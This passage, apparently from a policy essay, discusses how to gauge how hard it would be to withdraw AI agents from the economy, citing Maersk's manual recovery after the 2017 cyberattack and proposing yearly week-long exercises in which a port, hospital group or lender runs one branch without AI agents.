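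Another sign is how long people would take to replace the software. In June 2017 a cyberattack disabled most of the shipping company Maersk's computers. Staff handled cargo with paper, phones and messaging apps while engineers rebuilt the network in about ten days, and the company's chairman later said volumes had dropped by only 20%. Staff could do this because they still knew how the work was done. A company whose last experienced planner retired ten years ago might need months to get work moving again.

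To find out before an emergency how hard it would be to withdraw AI agents, governments could have a port, a hospital group or a large lender run one branch without them for a week each year. If the branch loses 10% of its business in the first year and 60% in the fifth, withdrawal is becoming much harder, even if customers are satisfied. The results would also show which skills and spare equipment are worth paying for. But a failing branch can borrow staff and supplies from other branches, which a whole economy can't do, so a successful exercise would be better evidence about a firm or a sector than about the economy.
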